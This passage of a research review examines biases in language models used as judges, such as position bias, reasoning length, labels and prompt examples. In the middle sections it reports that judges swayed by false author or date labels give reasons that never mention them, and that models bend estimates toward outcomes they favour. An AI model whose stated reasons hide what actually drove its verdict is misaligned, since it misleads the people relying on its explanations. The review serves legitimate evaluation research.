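| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7, 48.8 | 75.4, 33.4 |

Without reasoning, the judge has to compare two whole texts and give its verdict in the next token, which Wang, Zhang and Choi argue takes a more powerful model. Writing an explanation lets a small model describe each answer before comparing them, and this benefit outweighs the information lost through sharpening. Prometheus-2-7B scored 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, so position bias alone should not cause this. The model may have confused the symbols for "first is better" and "second is better".

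Whether the small models need to reason depends on the format. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.8% on RewardBench when it saw both answers together and scored each, and 79.3% when it scored them in separate prompts. It reached only 74.2% when it reasoned and then picked a winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi therefore recommend pointwise scoring without reasoning for small judges, and pairwise ranking without reasoning for large ones.

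### Position bias after written reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that chain of thought often makes judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. It does not have a consistent effect on position bias. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much a judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. For GPT-4o's pairwise rankings on RewardBench, the average change was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. The average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without.

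A number between 0 and 1 equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1. So with reasoning, GPT-4o must have reversed its preference almost completely on about 8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and hardly changed it on the rest. Without reasoning, its preference shifted by smaller amounts on more pairs. Its position bias was equally large on average, but with reasoning it gave firm, contradictory verdicts instead of hesitant ones.

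Position bias is easier to correct when swapping the order of the answers shifts the judge's probabilities only slightly. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, so A wins. If reasoning sharpens these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.50, which no longer shows which answer the judge prefers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when the final verdicts from the two orders were combined, and 73.1% when the probabilities were averaged before choosing a winner. The judge could also call a tie in this test. It wrote out its reasoning, so the gain from averaging shows that sharpening had not removed all the useful information from the probabilities.

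Intermediate steps can reduce both bias and accuracy. When GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench answers at once, writing out all the pairwise comparisons first lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 83.7%. It also lowered the correlation between an answer's position and its rank from 0.056 to 0.041.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a much larger effect of reasoning on position bias, but in a task that involved choosing rather than judging. Their models picked one of two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. When the portfolio with the higher return is also riskier, neither choice is correct, because the decision depends on how much risk one accepts.

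Buchanan and Foster express position bias in log-odds, where zero means no bias and positive values mean a bias towards the first option. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 0.172, which corresponds to a 54% chance of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios. With reasoning, its bias was 2.628, which corresponds to a 93% chance.

Sharpening alone could produce part of this increase, since it also strengthens the model's response to the portfolios themselves. Dividing the bias by the estimated strength of that response gives a fairer comparison. The table lists the figure without reasoning first.

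| Model | Position bias | Bias relative to the response to content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172, 2.628 | 4.5, 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384, 1.520 | 3.9, 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717, 2.134 | 2.9, 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305, −1.141 | 1.0, −1.9 |

Llama's bias grew fifteenfold in log-odds but only about threefold relative to content. In terms of the earlier ten-pair example, reasoning widened the perceived gaps but increased the position bonus even more. It did the same for Ministral and Gemma. Qwen's bias seems to have changed direction, but the choice of portfolios may explain the reversal, because on randomly chosen pairs of portfolios the bias was already about −1.0 without reasoning.

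Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may make the choice depend on how the text happens to begin, or may rationalise a preference for a position. Their result matters mainly for close decisions. In a separate test without reasoning, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, but it decided 42% of choices between portfolios of equal estimated value. The effect may not carry over to judging. In a test by Wang, Zhang and Choi, where Llama-3.1-8B picked the better of two answers, reasoning slightly increased the average movement on RewardBench, from 0.329 to 0.357, but reduced it on MT-Bench, from 0.355 to 0.312.

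### Whether the written reasons reveal a bias

Written reasons could still be useful if they showed a reader when something irrelevant had affected the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by putting false labels on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of explanatory answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. One kind of label gave the source of a text as a human, an expert, a language model or unknown, and the other gave its date as 1950 or 2025.

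GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge picked the first text when that text had the favoured label than when the second text had it.

| Favoured label, other label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
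| Human, language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human, unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

An "expert" label had a larger effect than a "human" one. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped. Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A judge that treated the dates as accurate might reasonably prefer a newer explanation of a scientific question, but it should then give the date as a reason.

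However, the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. The experiment shows that justifications written after a verdict can hide a bias, but it does not show whether reasoning written beforehand would hide it too. Asking for the reason first would test this.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, again had judges give the verdict before the reasons, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Gender labels moved the verdicts by between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction, so the smallest shifts in the table above may be chance. Most judges again mentioned the labels rarely or never. The main exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B on ELI5, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but their verdicts still shifted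 by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, they mentioned it in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their verdicts shifted nearly as much, by 31 and 29 points.

A judge may also mention a label that has little or no effect on its verdicts. On ELI5, the same two judges referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, but the labels moved their verdicts by 0 and −3 points. Someone relying on the reasons would therefore miss some biases and suspect others that aren't there. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is a more reliable test.

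Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make a judge's verdict depend on its stated reasons. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source text, and cannot change the notes later. It then scores the answers using only these notes and ranks them by score. On a set of 1,000 summaries, false labels affected both rankings and explanations, and judges with fixed notes were markedly more stable than the baselines. Fixing the notes prevents a judge from rewriting its evidence to suit its verdict, but if the labels are visible from the start, they can still influence which passages it cites.

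## Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

Longer reasoning makes a judge more accurate when the verdict depends on something it can check, such as a calculation, but it does not reliably reduce its bias. Many studies only compare how much bias comes with long and short traces (the text a model writes while it reasons). But models tend to write longer traces for hard questions, where even a small bias can decide the answer, so a link between trace length and bias may be due to the difficulty of the questions.

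### Low and medium effort in ten judges

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges assessed whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Each judge worked at low and medium reasoning effort with each of three increasingly detailed prompts, for a total of 60 versions.

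Besides accuracy, they measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. A judge that accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects right ones has a leniency of 50%. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when only one thing about the judge varies.

| What varies | Accuracy | Share of verdicts that change | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
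| Detail of the prompt | 0.4 | 2.5 | 18.1 |
| Model | 1.2 | 4.1 | 23.2 |

No effect of reasoning effort was statistically significant. About 12 of the 600 verdicts changed with effort, but accuracy changed by less than one verdict, so about as many verdicts became wrong as became right. The judges did not repeat the task at the same effort, so some of the 12 changes may have been random.

Extra reasoning had little room to help, however, because the prompt included the verified answer and the judge mainly had to decide whether two answers matched. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600. For 553 of the questions, the "correct" verdict was the one that at least 90% of the 60 versions gave, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. The other 47 questions, which the researchers resolved by hand, are a better test. On these, changing the effort changed 13.5%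 of verdicts but shifted accuracy by only 0.3 points. The researchers did not try high effort or turn reasoning off.

### Where reasoning helps a judge

Reasoning matters more when the judge has to work out for itself which answer is right. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with thinking on and off. Relative to the extra computation, thinking helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The judges wrote a short explanation even with thinking off, so the study compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

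One of their examples shows how checking can overcome a preference for detail. The problem was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the total is 8. One of the two answers missed that second factor. With thinking off, the judge preferred that answer for its more detailed explanations. With thinking on, it did the calculation and chose the other.

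In other cases, reasoning is unnecessary. When one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge chose correctly both with and without thinking, so thinking only added computation.

Reasoning can also bring in irrelevant considerations. On a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, the judge chose the better answer with thinking off. With thinking on, it chose the worse one, criticising the better answer for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one. But it also seems to have been mistaken about which option was correct, so the irrelevant criticism may not have caused the error. Zhang and colleagues do not count how often each pattern occurs.

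### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning helps on only some pairs, a judge could save most of the computation by reasoning only on those. Asking the judge to identify those pairs does not work. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason about a pair, the answer was yes more than 99.5% of the time.

Their method, RACER, trains a small separate network to choose. Both modes first judge 40,000 training pairs, which shows for each pair whether each mode was right and how many tokens it used. The network reads a numerical representation of the question and the two answers, and outputs a probability of turning thinking on. If $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the cost relative to judging without thinking, and $C$ is the budget, then the network's policy $\pi$ should solve

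$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C.$$

Training does this by applying a penalty $\lambda$ to each unit of resource use, which rises when the budget is tight. Suppose thinking would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.9 and use five extra units. If the penalty is 0.05 per unit, the gain of 0.30 exceeds the total penalty of 0.25, so the network should choose thinking. If the penalty is 0.10 per unit, the network should not choose thinking, because the total penalty of 0.50 exceeds the gain.

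New pairs may differ from the training pairs, so RACER also prepares for a less favourable mix. During training, it gives a pair with reward $r_i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r - r_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. Pairs that the current policy gets wrong therefore count for more. A similar weight on expensive pairs can protect the budget, but Zhang and colleagues turned it off in their main benchmark tests.

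In one test, the router chose between Llama 3.1 8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary model was right on 67.3% of pairs, and the reasoning model was right on 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. Routing reached 79.4% at about twice the ordinary model's cost and 80.9% at about three times. Routing slightly outperformed constant reasoning, so the ordinary model must get some pairs right that the reasoning model gets wrong. With the Qwen3 judges, RACER's accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than that of the best competing routing method. The study did not test whether routing changes position bias or any other bias.

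### Why longer traces can look more biased

Most of the research on reasoning length and bias concerns tasks other than judging. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) links longer traces to stronger position bias on multiple-choice questions in 12 of 13 configurations. *BiasTrace* (2026) finds that longer traces from Qwen3 models more often end in biased outputs, with the odds rising about fourfold for each unit of log length. After adjusting for length, the odds are about 2.5 times as high for traces labelled as overthinking.

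*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a weaker link across three tests of social stereotypes. Answers were slightly less likely to be correct when the reasoning was longer. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.23, so length accounts for only about 2% to 5% of the variation in correctness.

Such correlations can arise even if length has no effect on bias. In the earlier ten-pair example, the plain judge flipped on the five pairs whose perceived gap was below its position bonus of 1. If this judge also reasons longer when the two answers are closer, the five pairs that flip have the five longest traces. Length then perfectly predicts which pairs flip, although the position bonus is the same for every pair and the extra reasoning has no effect on it.

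The correlation can even hide a benefit. If longer reasoning widens the five smallest gaps by 30%, the gaps of 0.8 and 0.9 grow past 1 and those two pairs no longer flip. But three of the five pairs with long traces still flip, compared with none of those with short traces, so longer reasoning looks harmful although it has removed two flips.

### When longer traces look less biased

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found the opposite correlation in most of the models they tested. They asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet, and that an estimate above a certain threshold would send money to a good cause and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. Half of the prompts reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model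 that ignored the bet should land on the good side about half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates that land there,

$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5).$$

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6. In most non-Qwen models, longer traces were less biased. Question difficulty does not explain this, because the pattern also held within eight of the nine questions for Claude Opus 4.7.

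The model's first estimate better explains the correlation between longer reasoning and less bias. Most models reasoned longer, and revised their estimate more often, when the first one fell on the bad side. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side in 92% of cases when its first estimate was on the good side, but in only 48% when it was on the bad side. The formula gives these groups biases of 0.84 and −0.04. If the traces in the second group are longer, length will be associated with less bias even if the extra reasoning has no effect. Betley and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from this correlation that longer reasoning prevents bias.

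*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect across various reasoning tasks. A model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess, it tends to keep reconsidering. Dang, Li and colleagues tested the causal link with two interventions. A judge might likewise reason longer when it initially prefers one answer and then finds an error in it.

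In the giraffe task, moreover, the last estimate in a trace was more biased than the first in every model. Yet higher effort settings lowered the bias, both in this task and in one where the model had to choose a leisure activity at random. This is stronger evidence that reasoning can help, because the researchers set the effort, so the model's first estimate could not affect it. The two findings could both hold if higher effort changes how a model approaches the question from the start, as well as how long it revises.

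### Which experiments remove the confounding

An experimenter can avoid both problems by giving the same questions to the same model at several reasoning budgets. The questions are equally hard at each budget, and the model's first guess cannot determine which budget it gets. As the giraffe task shows, comparing long and short traces on the same question is not enough, because the model's first guess can still vary from run to run.

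Another approach is to cut off a finished trace at several points and ask for an answer each time. The question and the first guess stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the reasoning between cut-offs. But a long trace cut off after 500 tokens may differ from the trace of a model that had to be brief, since the brief model may reach its conclusion sooner. The comparison also has to include short traces at every cut-off, for example by carrying their final answers forward. Otherwise the later cut-offs will include only the questions that needed long reasoning.

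Raising the limit on thinking tokens lengthens reasoning only if the model uses the extra tokens. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many the models used. The table gives the averages.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
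| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew substantially with the limit and stayed within it. For GPT-5.1, the three higher limits were effectively the same setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even at a limit of zero, and the length of their reasoning depended mostly on the model, so their results are closer to correlational evidence than to experimental evidence.

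The study used 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases known from human psychology. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a biasing feature. If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average answers to these two versions on a scale with $n$ options,

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive $s$ means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift of two points in that direction gives $s = 0.2$.

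No model became reliably less biased with more reasoning. The size of Claude's bias rose by 0.003 each time the number of tokens used doubled, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kraishan also compared the reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model without thinking. The reasoning models' biases were larger by an average of 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The biases in these comparisons were mostly between 0.24 and 0.30, so the interval makes a large reduction unlikely.

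Some of what the study counts as bias may not be an error. The largest shift, −0.586, was in the tests of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kraishan notes that a model that maximised expected value would also shift in this direction, and there is no reason to expect longer reasoning to change that. But reasoning had no reliable effect on any of the six biases considered separately, including anchoring, where being swayed by an irrelevant number is clearly an error. The results do not cover reasoning much longer than about 3,400 tokens.

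Two further studies test position bias, which is closer to the problem of judging. On MMLU multiple-choice questions, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some models became more biased when given five examples with only answers, but that bias was consistently low when the examples included written reasoning. This goes against the correlation in *More Thinking, More Bias*, although the worked examples may have helped in some way other than prompting the models to reason.

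Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as one between consistency and mercy. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, with the order of the two options swapped half the time. They call a dilemma locked if the model's most common answer was the same letter in both orders. When they turned reasoning on, locked dilemmas fell from 7 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with no preference would appear locked on about 6 of the 18 by chance, so these drops are only weak evidence that reasoning reduces bias.

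In a separate test, Won and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings and found at most one locked dilemma at each. This does not show that effort is ineffective, because there was almost no position bias to remove. The settings also had a limited effect on whether the model reasoned at all. It never reasoned at the two lowest settings, and did so in only 157 of 720 answers at the highest.

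### How reasoning can amplify a bias or remove it

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) proposes a mechanism that could explain why reasoning sometimes reduces bias and sometimes increases it. It compares pairs of cases that should get the same answer and tracks the model's confidence as it reasons about each one. Reasoning makes the model more confident in whichever answer it is already leaning towards. This can remove a difference between the two cases if the model leans towards the same answer in both, but it can also turn a small difference into confident, opposite answers if the model leans towards a different answer in each.

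A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that each step of reasoning adds a fixed amount $d$ to the log-odds of answer A. After $k$ steps, the probability of A is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kd}}.$$

The table gives this probability for two versions of the same case that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In the second column, the detail changes only how fast the evidence for A builds up ($d$ is 0.3 in one version and 0.1 in the other). In the third, it reverses the direction of the evidence ($d$ is 0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other).

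| Steps | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% and 62% | 62% and 38% |
| 10 | 95% and 73% | 73% and 27% |
| 50 | 100% and 99% | 99% and 1% |

The evidence for this mechanism is partly circular. The study groups the pairs by whether the model's final answers agree, so pairs that end in disagreement must end up with a gap between them. But the gap also grew as the reasoning went on, on average across nine combinations of model and dataset, which the grouping does not guarantee. The study concerns fairness, and nobody has yet shown that the same thing happens in models used as judges.

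If it does, longer reasoning may not change a judge's flip rate. In a close pair, the position bonus $b$ is larger than the quality gap $m$, so the judge drifts towards opposite answers in the two orders. Reasoning that only scales both numbers equally makes the judge more confident in both contradictory verdicts, much as written reasoning sharpened GPT-4o's preferences. To prevent the flip, reasoning has to increase $m$ relative to $b$, for example by finding the missing factor of 7, but a pair of good poems may contain no such error.

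## Examples and warnings about bias in the judge's prompt

Solved examples and warnings in the prompt can change a judge's verdicts a great deal. A warning that names a bias often helps against fake citations and false majorities, but hardly at all against length bias. Examples have produced larger gains in accuracy, but some of these gains are too large to come from removing a bias. A lopsided set of examples can also introduce a new bias.

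### What a judge can pick up from examples

In-context examples can convey the required format, how strict to be, or which cue to ignore. They also have properties that the prompt's writer may not have chosen deliberately, such as the share of "yes" verdicts, the order of the examples and the letter attached to the winning answer. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites work from 2021 and 2022 in which GPT-3 favoured the most common label in its examples, and reordering the examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points. The three examples that Zheng and colleagues used at least had balanced labels.

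Even one example can give the judge a scale for its scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) first scores one answer from the same category, then shows the judge that score while it scores the others. Its variants use a good answer, a bad one, one of each, or, as a control, an answer from a different category.

A previous score left in the prompt by accident can also change how strictly a judge scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its previous score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores on average. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage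 points. The exact number made little difference in the few cases examined more closely, so the judges may have reacted more to the earlier failure than to the score itself.

Examples do not always convey the intended standard to the judge. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), adding one example for each possible label, chosen from cases on which human raters agreed, barely improved the judges' agreement with people, with a few exceptions. One was Claude 3 Sonnet, whose agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Such low initial agreement suggests that the judge was using the scale differently from the raters, a problem that an example can fix. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews similar evidence and casts doubt on whether judges reliably use new information or instructions from the prompt.

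Detailed prompts can still make a judge stricter. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, 81.3% of the judges' errors with the basic prompt came from accepting wrong answers. With the longest prompt, the share fell to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Hundreds of examples, and a preference for the letter A

Once models could read much longer prompts, researchers tried giving judges many more examples. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score a Llama model's solutions to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of the scores changed when GPT-4o scored the same solutions again. Examples with scores and explanations made it more consistent. Adding more of them helped further, but the improvement stopped by 256 examples. Adding questions and answers without scores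 made almost no difference.

GPT-4o had written the scores and explanations in the examples itself, so the examples could make its scoring more consistent but provided no outside correction if its standard was wrong. To check quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare evaluations written with and without the examples. It preferred those written with many examples, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because GPT-4o was judging its own work.

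Song and colleagues also asked models to pick a symbol at random from a list. GPT-4o tended to pick symbols such as "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick whatever came last. As Zheng and colleagues found with Claude-v1, a preference for the label "A" can look like a preference for the first position. Let $p$ be the bonus for coming first and $s$ the bonus for the letter A. With the usual labels, the first answer's total bonus is

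$$b_{\text{usual}} = p + s,$$

and if the first answer is labelled "B" instead, its advantage over the second is

$$b_{\text{reversed}} = p - s.$$

Half the sum of the two is $p$, and half the difference is $s$. Song and colleagues ran all four combinations of order and labels and pooled the verdicts. In this simple model, swapping the answers while keeping the label "A" on whichever one comes first already cancels both bonuses, so the other two runs mainly help to tell the bonuses apart.

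### Examples skewed towards acceptance

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the balance of labels in the examples affects a judge. A video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered questions about short films, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The judge's prompt contained four examples with "yes" or "no" verdicts. For each of two collections of questions, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, the judge assessed the same 200 answers with four different sets of examples, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the examples.

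Two people independently labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of them for NExT-QA and 86% for MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the disagreements. By the resulting labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable. The table shows the judge's acceptance rate, followed by the number of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

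| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0%, 33 and 30 | 64.0%, 31 and 30 |
| 2 | 55.5%, 40 and 42 | 61.5%, 35 and 39 |
| 2 (another set) | 55.0%, 33 and 36 | 66.0%, 32 and 27 |
| 3 | 86.0%, 66 and 7 | 83.0%, 52 and 13 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human standard on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "no" examples, it stayed within 1.5 points of the standard. On the full NExT-QA test, the same video model scored 82% with three "yes" examples and about 55% with the other three sets. Without a check of the examples, this difference could have been mistaken for a large improvement in the video model.

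The problem hardly shows in the judge's accuracy. On NExT-QA it made 73 errors with three "yes" examples, fewer than the 82 it made with one of the balanced sets. But the kind of error changed. With the other sets, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out, so the acceptance rate was about right even though roughly a third of the verdicts were wrong. Balanced examples can therefore correct a benchmark score without making individual verdicts reliable.

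Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "yes" examples reinforce this tendency while "no" examples have to overcome it. They did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would test the idea. With balanced examples, the judge did not accept noticeably more answers than people did. Another possible explanation is that many of the rejected answers were close calls and few of the accepted ones were. Even if both kinds of example influenced the judge equally, "yes" examples would then change many verdicts and "no" examples few.

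The result also rests on only one set of examples skewed towards "yes" and one skewed towards "no". The "yes" set had a different mix of question types, but accuracy varied too little by type to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. The accepted answers in the "yes" set may also have been only loose matches, which would have taught the judge a lower standard. In that case, the number of "yes" labels might matter less than which answers the examples accepted. Prompts with a single example provide some further evidence about the labels, since acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher when that example was a "yes".

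The choice of example can matter more than whether the prompt includes one. Across five prompts that each contained a different example, the score on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. The best example raised the score by 16 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels, averaging over at least four sets of examples, and comparing the results with those from a prompt without examples and with human verdicts.

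### Examples of resisting a bias

Wang and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek-R1 with V3 and Llama 3.3 with its distilled version, also tested three ways to reduce bias. The first was to give the judge five solved examples for each bias. The second was a warning telling the judge to make up its own mind, check claims of authority, consider every position equally and ignore irrelevant details. The third was a request to check its reasoning for bias, which didn't name any specific biases.

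They tested the remedies on Truthy-DPO, which contains pairs of answers, and on chemistry questions with ten options. The first column of figures in the table, from the original bias test, shows accuracy without any claim about what most people preferred. The other columns show accuracy when the prompt falsely said that most people preferred a wrong answer. Truthy-DPO figures come first, followed by those for chemistry.

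| Judge | No claim | Claim | With warning | With self-reflection | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.43 | 0.72, 0.39 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.50 | 0.43, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.46 |
| Distilled Llama | 0.62, 0.34 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.54, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.30 |
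| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63, 0.76 | 0.50, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.89 | 0.57, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.81 |
| Average | 0.64, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.54 |

The examples helped most on Truthy-DPO, where they raised average accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74. They had an erratic effect on chemistry, raising Llama 3.3's accuracy by 38 points and lowering GPT-4o's by 13. The false majority had not lowered average accuracy in chemistry, so there was little harm to undo. Wang and colleagues did not test the remedies on the Emerton dataset, where the false majority had done the most damage.

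### Do the examples teach judgement?

One of the examples for bandwagon bias is a question about the formula of sulfuric acid, with four options and a claim that 90% of chemistry students chose H₂SO₃. The example gives H₂SO₄ as the correct answer, with an explanation that the students' choice is irrelevant to the facts but no chemical reason for the answer. This may teach a judge to disregard such claims if it can already identify the formula. Otherwise, the example gives the judge nothing to use on the next question, except perhaps the idea that the majority is wrong.

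That lesson would have been very useful in the test, where the claimed majority always favoured a wrong answer. With only two answers to choose from, a judge that always voted against the majority would have been right every time. The accuracy figures give some reason to suspect this. A judge that simply ignored the claim should return to its accuracy without it, which was 0.64 on average. With the warning, average accuracy was 0.66, about what one would expect if the bias had disappeared. With the examples it was 0.74, and all five judges did better than they had without any claim. If they voted against the majority on 28% of the pairs and judged the rest as usual, their accuracy would be

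$$0.28 + 0.72 \times 0.64 \approx 0.74.$$

The results for authority bias on Truthy-DPO are similar. A fake authority had lowered average accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.64, but the examples raised it to 0.78. On chemistry, the fake authority had lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.39, and the three remedies brought it back to between 0.51 and 0.55, which looks much more like the removal of a bias.

A more favourable explanation for the extra gains is that the reasoning in the examples stresses factual accuracy, which may suit Truthy-DPO, a dataset about truthfulness. But in the position test on the same dataset, where there was no cue to vote against, the examples lowered accuracy. A decisive test would attach the majority claim to the right answer. A judge that ignores the claim would keep its accuracy of 0.64, while one that votes against it on 28% of the pairs would fall to 0.46.

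The position test also shows that an example can warn about the wrong problem. One example includes an instruction to pay special attention to the first option, gives the third as correct, and explains that the instruction is irrelevant. The test contained no such instruction and only varied where the answers appeared. On Truthy-DPO, the examples lowered average accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65 when the right answer came first and from 0.74 to 0.69 when it came second. The paper's text reports a gain for the first position, but its table shows a loss.

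These averages combine judges that changed in different ways. GPT-4o was 7 points more accurate when the right answer came second, but with the examples it was 10 points more accurate when the right answer came first. DeepSeek-R1 still did better when the right answer came second, but the gap grew from 4 to 16 points.

The examples helped more clearly in the distraction test. Without them, Llama 3.3's accuracy on Truthy-DPO was 0.45 when an irrelevant remark concerned the right answer and 0.73 when it concerned the wrong one. With them, the figures were 0.59 and 0.58. Its average accuracy hardly changed, but it no longer mattered which answer the remark was about. This result is more convincing than the one for false majorities because the test tried the remark on both right and wrong answers.

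### Warnings that name the bias

A warning is simpler than a set of examples and has no labels to balance. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025), naming the biases in the prompt improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges tested, only slightly. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% in a test with longer wrong answers and from 65.6% to 66.4% in a test with false majorities.

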